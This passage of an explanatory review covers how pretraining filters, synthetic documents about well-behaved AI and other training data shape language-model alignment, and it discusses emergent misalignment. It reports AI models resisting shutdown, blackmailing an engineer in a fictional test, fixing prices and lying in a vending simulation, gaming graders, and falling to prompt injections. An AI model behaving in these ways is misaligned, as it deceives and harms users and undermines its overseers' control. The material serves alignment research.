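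The result undermines *Deep Ignorance* less than it may seem to. The "safe" text in the first row contained all the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, but in the opposite order. When Li and colleagues removed that knowledge as well, the harmful answers almost disappeared. O'Brien and colleagues filtered by subject, which is closer to the last row, and their models lost very little general ability. The loss was heavy in the artificial world probably because so much of that world concerns drugs with unsafe effects, whereas hazardous biology makes up a tiny share of the text on the real web.

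It does show that a filter's definition of harm matters a lot. Descriptions of side effects help patients and doctors, so few developers would want to remove them all. When harmless and harmful uses depend on the same facts, a developer has to either remove some useful knowledge or accept some chance that the model will use the facts to cause harm.

### Does a model need bad examples?

Developers also filter out insults, hatred and other toxic content, but the evidence for this is less favourable than for filtering out knowledge. Studies mentioned in the first section found that this filtering makes models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues also summarise two studies from 2025, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one cited earlier). They report that models trained on text filtered for toxic or harmful content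 and then trained to be safe were sometimes easier to manipulate through their prompts than models that had seen the unfiltered text.

Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to resist it. They argue that post-training has to teach the model to tell harmful responses from acceptable ones. If pretraining included both, the model may already represent the difference clearly, and post-training only has to teach it to refuse the harmful ones. If pretraining included little harmful text, the model may distinguish the two less clearly, and an unusual prompt can more easily lead it to produce a harmful response.

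O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini and colleagues' models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably easier to mislead with prompts containing examples of bad answers. The disadvantage has now appeared in two sets of tests, but both used the same small models.

They propose that filtering works for knowledge but not for *propensities*, tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model can't easily guess it without them. Being rude takes no special information, and a model can pick up the tendency from a few examples in its prompt. The next section touches on whether filtering text about AI can change how a model behaves as an AI, which is also a question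 about propensities.

This distinction fits the results, but O'Brien and colleagues proposed it after seeing them. Their main experiment could not have shown whether filtering made refusals harder to teach, because the *Deep Ignorance* models were not trained to act as assistants or to refuse requests.

Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered models generalised from this training better than the unfiltered one, which is the opposite of what the contrast argument would predict if it applied to every kind of filtering. This may be because medical language is unfamiliar to a filtered model, and so easy to recognise as something to refuse. However, medical questions are usually polite and factual, so the result is weak evidence about toxic text.

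Developers can also keep harmful text and label it. Li and colleagues' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", about every hundred words in the pretraining text, and names the type of harm if there is one. The model learns to produce these verdicts as it writes and to stop after an unsafe one. In the artificial drug world, the method cut harmful answers to 7.6% and 2.2% under the two kinds of pressure, while the model answered 75.0% of safe questions correctly. Models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on real web text also resisted manipulation better with the verdicts than without them. Their post-training examples also contained matching verdicts, so some of the improvement may come from post-training.

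## Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining data

Filtering can keep a model from learning particular facts, but it is less clear that it can change how a model tends to behave. A developer can also add text that shows the behaviour they want. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI, and much of the effect survived post-training. But the tests closely resembled the added documents, and follow-up studies have had mixed results.

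### Why text about AI might matter

If a text begins by telling the reader that they are an AI assistant, a pretrained model predicts what an AI would do next. Much of the web's text about AI is unflattering, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model trained on this text may learn to predict that an AI will be deceptive, and then behave deceptively when prompted to act as one. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. *Misaligned* behaviour, such as lying or resisting shutdown, conflicts with what a model's developers and users want.

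Tice and colleagues call a model's tendencies before any post-training its *alignment prior*. This is the distribution over aligned and misaligned actions that the model draws from when prompted to act as a particular character.

Suppose a training collection contains 100 passages in which an AI is about to be shut down, and the AI resists in 60 of them. A model that simply reproduced these frequencies would resist 60% of the time. If a developer added 900 passages in which the AI accepts the shutdown, the figure would fall to 6%. If the developer instead removed the original 100, the model's response would depend on how people and other characters behave in the remaining text. Real models also generalise, but the example shows why adding text might work better than removing it. By the same arithmetic, adding 900 passages in which the AI resists would raise the figure to 96%, though the experiments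 found no effect that strong.

### The four models

Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The setup closely follows that of *Deep Ignorance*, and the first model starts from one of that study's checkpoints. The models differ in what they read about AI:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text, with whatever it happens to contain about AI.
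- **Filtered:** the same text without most discussion of AI. A blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including anything that named an AI company or that mentioned robots alongside words such as "kills" or "deceives". Other documents, repeated, filled the gap.
- **Misaligned examples:** the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, making up about 1% of the tokens.
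- **Aligned examples:** the unfiltered text plus the same amount of synthetic text about AI systems that behave well.

To test the models, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

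Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each one, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the aligned action, and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one. The documents are written as news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

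The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training, averaged over eight versions of the prompt:

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance and may reflect confusion as much as a learned expectation that AI behaves badly. Still, removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions, as the hypothesis predicts.

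Adding the aligned examples lowered the rate much further. One possible reason is that many of these documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and then decides against it, whereas the filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI in such situations. Combining filtering with the added documents lowered the rate to 4% on both sets, only slightly better than adding documents alone.

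### What the held-out questions test

The synthetic documents were written for the first set of questions, so a model could score well on that set by remembering what the AI did in a nearly identical story. But the aligned examples also lowered misaligned choices on the held-out questions from 40% to 6%, which is proportionally at least as large a drop as on the first set. The model must therefore have learned something more general than the answers to particular scenarios.

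The model may still have learned something quite simple. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about the same kinds of risk. To check the questions, Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that the questions have clear answers, but also that one easily recognised feature separates the two options. A model could do well on the held-out set by learning that, in texts like these, the AI picks the option that leaves people in control. The set does not test whether the model would behave the same way in an ordinary conversation or during a task where the options aren't listed.

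The misaligned examples made no difference on the held-out questions when Tice and colleagues spread them across all of training. When they added the examples only during midtraining, the rate rose to 60%. Misaligned examples can therefore also affect new scenarios, but in this experiment the effect depended on when the model saw them.

### What survived post-training

Next, Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, adapted from Olmo 3's. It used about 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained versions with the synthetic documents included only in midtraining (the last 9% of training before post-training) or only in an extra billion tokens after midtraining. These versions were trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth as many as the others.

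The table shows the results on the questions with matching documents. For the last column, the model was told in a *system prompt* (an instruction placed before the question) that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Model | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
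| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned examples in the extra billion tokens | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | – | 17% | 8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | – | 15% | 13% |

Filtering had little lasting effect, but the aligned examples still made a large difference after post-training. When both models had the system prompt, the model trained with these examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

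Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can add the documents late and still get most of the benefit. This would let a developer try several sets of documents without repeating the whole of pretraining. The results support this conclusion better with the system prompt than without it. Adding documents only in midtraining gave about four-fifths of the improvement from adding them throughout when the prompt was used, and about half when it wasn't. The extra billion tokens at the end did better than midtraining in both cases.

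The strangest result is that the model given misaligned examples throughout ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training, much like the argument about toxic text in the previous section. But the model's misalignment rate started to fall before post-training, early in midtraining, while it was still reading the same proportion of misaligned documents. And the models that read such documents only late ended up worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their setup that would account for this and do not have a full explanation.

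The last two rows of the table show Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, ordinary open models of about the same size, trained on far more text and without these synthetic documents. With the system prompt, Olmo 2 did slightly better than all but one of the experimental models. The exception, trained on filtered text with aligned examples throughout, had a marginally lower rate, at 7%. So the documents brought a fairly weak model up to a level that developers can also reach by other means. The study does not show how much they would add to a model that already scores well.

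### The cost to other abilities

Adding the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the average score on seven ability benchmarks from 49% to 45% when they were spread throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Spreading them throughout training lowered some scores by more than the average, from 85% to 74% on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and from 66% to 55% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

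These losses do not follow a clear pattern, though. A model trained on filtered text with aligned examples throughout scored 84% and 66% on the same two benchmarks, but dropped 11 points on school mathematics. The model with misaligned examples throughout also did badly on PIQA. Tice and colleagues point out that adding documents changed the order of the training data, which alone can affect scores. A loss of a few points seems plausible, but with one run per condition it is hard to separate from chance.

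### Objections and replies

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because each run cost about $35,000. They cite other research in which repeated training runs gave fairly stable results, and they measured their own models at several points in midtraining. This is a reasonable defence of the main finding, since a 36-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less convincing for the six-point rise from misaligned examples or for the differences between late and early insertion.

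They defend the simple questions by saying that models this small cannot carry out long tasks with tools, so a more realistic test would mostly measure incompetence. They chose to train several weak models on different data rather than one or two stronger ones. They also acknowledge that their questions measure tendencies, not whether a model would carry out a harmful plan. Their post-training left out reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about toxic content and misuse by people rather than AI systems that deceive or seek power.

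It is harder to rule out that the documents worked because they resembled the test questions. Tice and colleagues also added fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents written for the test questions. The researchers acknowledge that the resemblance may be the main reason for the difference. They also suggest that stories are mostly plot and scenery, and so contain fewer descriptions of what an AI should do.

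Misalignment rates hardly changed when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on 1.9 million harmless conversations, made up of Python problems and multiple-choice questions. However, the aligned examples did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment (covered in a later section), in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that different documents also failed to prevent it in a 70-billion-parameter model.

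### A test on a reasoning model

The most direct follow-up is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and about 340 million tokens of the documents that Tice and colleagues had published. They trained one version of the model on the aligned documents, another on the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

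On the original two-option questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The gaps were even smaller on the held-out questions, and they tended to disappear as reasoning training continued.

The researchers then tried tests that looked less like the documents. In chat tests, they checked whether the models followed OpenAI's written rules, deceived users or gave harmful advice. On most of these tests, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved about equally well. Both matched or beat the version trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on misaligned documents did best. On tests in which the model had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the averages for the three versions did not differ significantly.

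OpenAI suggests that documents about AI alignment, whether they show good or bad behaviour, may simply make the subject more prominent to the model. The model could then learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. That would also help explain why misaligned examples sometimes improved the models in the original study. If so, the behaviour shown in the documents would matter much less than the self-fulfilling hypothesis implies.

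This is a serious negative result for the method as Tice and colleagues first tested it, because OpenAI's test included reinforcement learning and realistic tasks, which theirs had left out. It does not rule out other versions, since OpenAI used one set of documents, added only in midtraining, and notes that a larger amount or earlier insertion might work better.

### Anthropic's use of the method

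Anthropic has reported much better results with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes how the company changed its training after earlier Claude models behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail.

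Their explanation is close to the self-fulfilling hypothesis. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat, so in an unfamiliar situation the model may have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. Supporting this, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

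They then trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's *constitution*, the company's written account of how Claude should think and behave, together with stories about AI characters who follow it. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail or anything like it, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. This result weakens the objection that such documents work only when they closely resemble the test. It also conflicts with the poor results Tice and colleagues got from fiction. Kutasov and colleagues' stories spelled out the characters' reasoning, and they used more capable models, but nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

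The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models kept improving. OpenAI found the opposite, possibly because it used a different kind of reinforcement learning. Anthropic used exercises meant to make the model less harmful, which reward the behaviour the documents describe. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems, which does not specifically reinforce what the model has learned about being a good AI.

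In Anthropic's report, fine-tuning on conversations was more effective than training on documents. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on a related set of tests from 22% to about 1%. The quality of the explanations mattered, since the rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution better.

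Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never chose blackmail in the company's tests. This continued use is the clearest evidence that a leading laboratory considers the approach worthwhile. How much the documents contribute is unclear, because Anthropic also improved its fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say that the documents cannot replace good reinforcement learning, and do not expect the documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

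### When later training points the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, investigated when the effect breaks down. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work out fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive.

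The largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, was trained on 190 million tokens of these documents. When the two motives conflicted, the version trained on the charter chose the fair crew 90% of the time, and the version trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had determined how the model interpreted ambiguous examples. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter model chose the fair crew only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

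The model that had stopped following the charter still knew its rules when asked about them in conversation, and endorsed them about as often as before. This is direct evidence for the worry about stated choices, because a developer who only asked the model what it valued would not have noticed that its behaviour had changed.

The documents also helped, to a limited extent, with rules that the fine-tuning examples did not cover. In a separate experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about the charter raised the 110-billion-parameter model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described these two rules without showing any AI applying them. Rules without fine-tuning examples are perhaps the most important case for alignment, because developers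 cannot demonstrate every situation a model will meet.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised fair choices by 34 points after fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning on the same task replaced fine-tuning and the model answered without reasoning first. When the model did reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

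The trading world is artificial, and most of these results come from single runs. Baines and colleagues also expect AI companies to have better recipes than the public ones used in these experiments. Still, real post-training data is bound to contain some examples that reward the wrong thing, and 2% is a small share.

Even unrelated training can remove the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The comparison favours the documents because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning, the advantage was gone. The models in *Alignment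 Pretraining* kept the effect through far more unrelated training, possibly because they were trained on at least a hundred times as much synthetic text.

### Early or late?

Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents late worked nearly as well as adding them early. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of all pretraining documents, in which an imagined assistant judges the text against a constitution. The comments resemble Li and colleagues' safety verdicts, described in the previous section, but those only label the text as safe or unsafe. In the comments, the assistant also explains its values, and the developers want the finished model to adopt its character.

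Minder and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on the comments from the start of pretraining, and another trained on the same comments only in midtraining. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training text, the first model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the second, which did no better than a model trained without the comments. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the advantage of starting early was only about 4 points, so it may grow with scale. However, adding the comments only in midtraining worked at least as well for making models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

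The two studies' results may differ because their tests did. The late documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described almost the same situations as the questions, so recent exposure may have been enough. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the model to apply its values in new situations, and early training may help more with that. Results in *Alignment Pretraining* weakly suggest the same pattern. The models were tested after post-training on the held-out questions, without a system prompt. The model that had read aligned examples throughout chose the misaligned action 10% of the time, compared with 22% for the one that had read them only in midtraining.

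With early insertion, changing the constitution would mean pretraining the model again. The improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers were written in the same voice as the comments. Further training on chemistry texts weakened it, though the models given the comments early still performed better than the others. Mixing in a small amount of the original safety data restored most of the lost improvement. Minder and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which erased the effect in OpenAI's experiment, so they could not test whether values learned from the start of pretraining would withstand it.

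## Training data with unexpected side effects

Tice and colleagues trained a model on documents about AI to change how it behaves as an AI. Training data can also change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. A *side effect* is a behaviour that a model learns from data that is not obviously about that behaviour. Anthropic reported a case in one of its own products in 2026, and researchers have since produced thousands more in small models. People who read the data predict its effects poorly, and language models predict them better. Newer tools look for side effects inside the model, though each tool misses some.

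### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents", according to the *System Card* (2026), the test report it published in May with the next version, Opus 4.8. The company found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic disclosed this in two sentences, without describing the training, giving its size or explaining how it found the problem. It gives the training as an example of a "training environment", which usually means a task for reinforcement learning. If the term has that meaning here, the model practised business dealings and received rewards for good results, rather than imitating written examples.

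In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and sets prices. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), several recent Claude models, including Opus 4.7, had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and did none of the other things.

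Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business than Opus 4.7. At the highest reasoning effort, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a worthless "membership". It also paid suppliers about twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Anthropic connects these losses to the missing training, but Andon Labs found a second likely cause. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of room and had to condense its earlier notes more than twice as often. At the lower "High" setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. The gap shrank from almost $8,000 to about $2,200, so much of the original gap may have come from information Opus 4.8 lost when it condensed its notes.

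The improvement in behaviour is also less reassuring than it looks, because when Opus 4.8 refused to collude, its reasoning was mostly about whether the simulation might punish collusion. Some older Claude models had refused on ethical grounds.

### What the "Training data review" covers

The "Training data review" section of the system card covers the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, not the texts or tasks it was trained on, and does not discuss the business training. Anthropic had Opus 4.7 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and rate how surprising or concerning each was, and researchers read some of the results.

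The main finding was that in about 0.1% of the episodes, Opus 4.8 tried to guess what would earn a good grade, even where this differed from what the task asked for. For example, it sometimes submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. A researcher reading 1,000 random transcripts would expect to find about one such case, so an automated review has a clear advantage here. Anthropic reports that this habit did not lead to more bad behaviour in the finished model. However, none of the tests specifically checked for this kind of gaming, according to a review of the assessment that Anthropic requested from Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Claude model.

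### Honesty gained, resistance lost

Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's tests, especially in coding. When asked to summarise a flawed piece of work, Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems 3.7% of the time, which Anthropic describes as almost a fivefold improvement. In another test, which involved tracing a value through deliberately misleading code, Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer by cutting corners on 25% of the problems, and Opus 4.8 never did. Anthropic calls these tests relatively simple.

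The gains were smaller on factual questions. Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers, mainly because it declined to answer more often. Its score for right answers minus wrong ones was about the same as before.

Opus 4.8 was also easier to manipulate in several settings. A *prompt injection* is a malicious instruction hidden in something that a model reads during a task, such as an email. The table shows how often such attacks succeeded when the models could reason before acting and had no extra safeguards:

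| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, at least one success in 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Coding, each attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Coding, at least one success in 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Computer use, each attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Computer use, at least one success in 200 attempts | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| Web browsing, each attempt | 40.0% | 31.5% |

The tool-use result is the weakest evidence of a decline, because it comes from 19 scenarios built around older attacks, and Anthropic considers the benchmark noisy for its newest models. The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios, but the number broken rose from one to seven.

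Opus 4.8 did better in the browser test, but the comparison favoured it because professional attackers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on the other models. Attacks tuned to one model often work less well on another.

Opus 4.8 with safeguards did better than Opus 4.7 in browsing but worse in computer use, where 5.1% of single attempts still succeeded against it, compared with 0.6% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that its safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice, but these results support that only for browsing.

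### Why two versions are not an experiment

The business training may have made Opus 4.7 both dishonest and hard to fool, but comparing it with Opus 4.8 can't establish this. Opus 4.8 is a general upgrade, and any other change to its data, rewards or training length could have affected its honesty or its resistance to attacks.

A controlled experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the business training, and run the same tests on both. Anthropic may have done something like this before it blamed that training for dishonesty, since it says it investigates how individual training environments affect alignment. It has published no such comparison, so outsiders have to rely on its word for the link.

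The link to prompt injection is weaker still, because Anthropic does not claim one. The removed training was meant to help the model deal with hostile agents, so removing it is a plausible cause. But Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 less often mistakes harmless content for an attack, and considers this a better balance. A model that had become less suspicious in general, for any reason, would show the same pattern.

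Results from later models suggest that honesty and resistance to attacks can improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports attack success rates of 0.6% per attempt in coding and 0.5% in computer use. On the benchmark that replaced the tool-use test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also had the best overall results in the company's automated alignment tests, although it made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

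Business skill may be harder to combine with honesty. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released shortly after Opus 4.8, as a step back towards the behaviour of the earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the test, and fabricated supplier bids while doing so. Neither result shows what training caused the behaviour. A model that is simply better at pursuing profit may also find more dishonest ways to do it.

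### Emergent misalignment

Practice in hard bargaining made a model less honest, which is not so surprising in hindsight. The first side effect to become widely known was much stranger. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

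The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. On eight selected open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humanity. The rate was much lower on a broader set of questions, so most of the model's answers were still normal.

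Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code did not have this effect either when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. Since the code was the same with or without the request, the model must have learned something from the deception.

### Three explanations

The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning selects a *persona*. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely. This is the same idea as the alignment prior in the previous section.

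A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model treats its assistant as an honest programmer with probability 99% and as a malicious one with probability 1%. An honest programmer leaves an unmentioned security flaw in 5% of programs, and a malicious one in 80%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the malicious character after one flawed program is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.14

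The probability of the malicious character is 72% after two flawed programs and 98% after three. A malicious character would also give bad answers to questions about ruling the world. If the user asks for a flawed program, both characters would supply one, so the probabilities don't change, which accounts for the security class result. Fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule, and real models seem to end up with a mixture of characters, since most of their answers remained normal.

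Some direct evidence supports this account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was linked to morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists two other kinds of explanation. The first is that side effects are ordinary learning, which depends on the details of the data and needs no special mechanism. Every gradient step changes a model's predictions on all text (see the first section), and some of those changes are bound to surprise people. The second involves the geometry of a model's internal activity, where many examples can each push the model very slightly in the same direction. The three explanations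 may be compatible, since a persona could be such a direction.

Each of them should make it possible to predict which data will have side effects. But researchers had only a few dozen known cases to test such predictions on. In one, training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were in the nineteenth century.

### Thousands of examples

Ye and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, built a collection of 6,575 datasets with side effects. The datasets cover eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century.

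Each dataset has about 150 questions and answers. To measure its effect, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it and had a language model judge the fine-tuned model's answers to between 75 and 96 test questions. They kept the dataset only if the behaviour became clearly more common than before training. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

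A language model that compared the datasets in pairs rated many of them as natural as samples from Tülu 3, a real post-training collection, but rated the insecure code far less natural. Human researchers who made the same kind of comparison agreed with the language model 54% of the time, disagreed 23% of the time, and rated the remaining pairs as equally natural.

Most of the effects found in one small model also appeared in others. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. The largest had 14 billion parameters, and 82% of the datasets affected it. A developer could therefore find some side effects by fine-tuning a small model on new data and testing it before training a large one. This check would work less well for the most surprising datasets, of which only 53% affected all five models. It would also catch only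 the behaviours the developer thinks to test.

These results don't measure how often side effects occur in ordinary training, because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that have them. The datasets they found are all synthetic and tiny compared with a real post-training collection. Many of the effects are modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. They also cite the business training as a reason for the study and say its dataset looked harmless, though Anthropic did not disclose that.

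### How well people and models predict side effects

The obvious safeguard is to have an expert read the data. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to read nine datasets each and guess which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. One of the nine was an easy case that openly contained the behaviour, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 guesses about 64 datasets and typically spent two or three minutes on each. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest, which they did about a third of the time.

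With eight options, a random guess should be right 12.5% of the time. But after the study, Ye and colleagues found that many of the datasets cause several of the behaviours, so they decided to accept any of these as a correct answer. That raised the score for random guessing to 50%. The table shows both ways of counting:

| Correct answer | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
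| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour it was built to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, clearly did better than the researchers on both measures. The researchers did somewhat better than chance, and their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, but most of their answers were only educated guesses.

The score of 86% is less impressive than it seems. When the model did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown, which is true of 67% of the datasets in the study. Someone who always gave this answer, without reading anything, would have scored slightly higher than the human experts. The second row of the table is a fairer measure of how well anyone understood a particular dataset.

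Ye and colleagues think the original model tends to answer questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, and that almost any fine-tuning makes it more likely to engage with them. This may explain why resisting shutdown is so common. If so, the side effect comes partly from the loss of those default responses and has little to do with what the data contains.

The test was also easier than the real task, because a developer doesn't get a list of eight possible behaviours. In a separate test on the whole collection, a language model named four possible side effects for each dataset without a list. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the intended behaviour. Larger models were not reliably better at prediction, so developers can't assume the problem will go away as models improve.

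### Screening data with persona vectors

A language model that reads a dataset can only judge what the text appears to say. Another approach is to measure how the text affects the model that will train on it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up.

The researchers had a model answer questions under two kinds of instructions, one that encouraged a trait and one that discouraged it. They averaged the model's internal activity in each case and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a *persona vector*, a direction in that activity that corresponds to the trait.

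To screen a dataset, they compared each training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same question x:

score = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

Here a is the model's internal activity while it processes an answer, and v is the persona vector, scaled to length one. Suppose the activity has only two dimensions and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the average of a is (2, 3) for the training answers and (1, 1) for the model's own answers, the difference is (1, 2), and the score is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. A positive score means training will probably push the model towards the trait.

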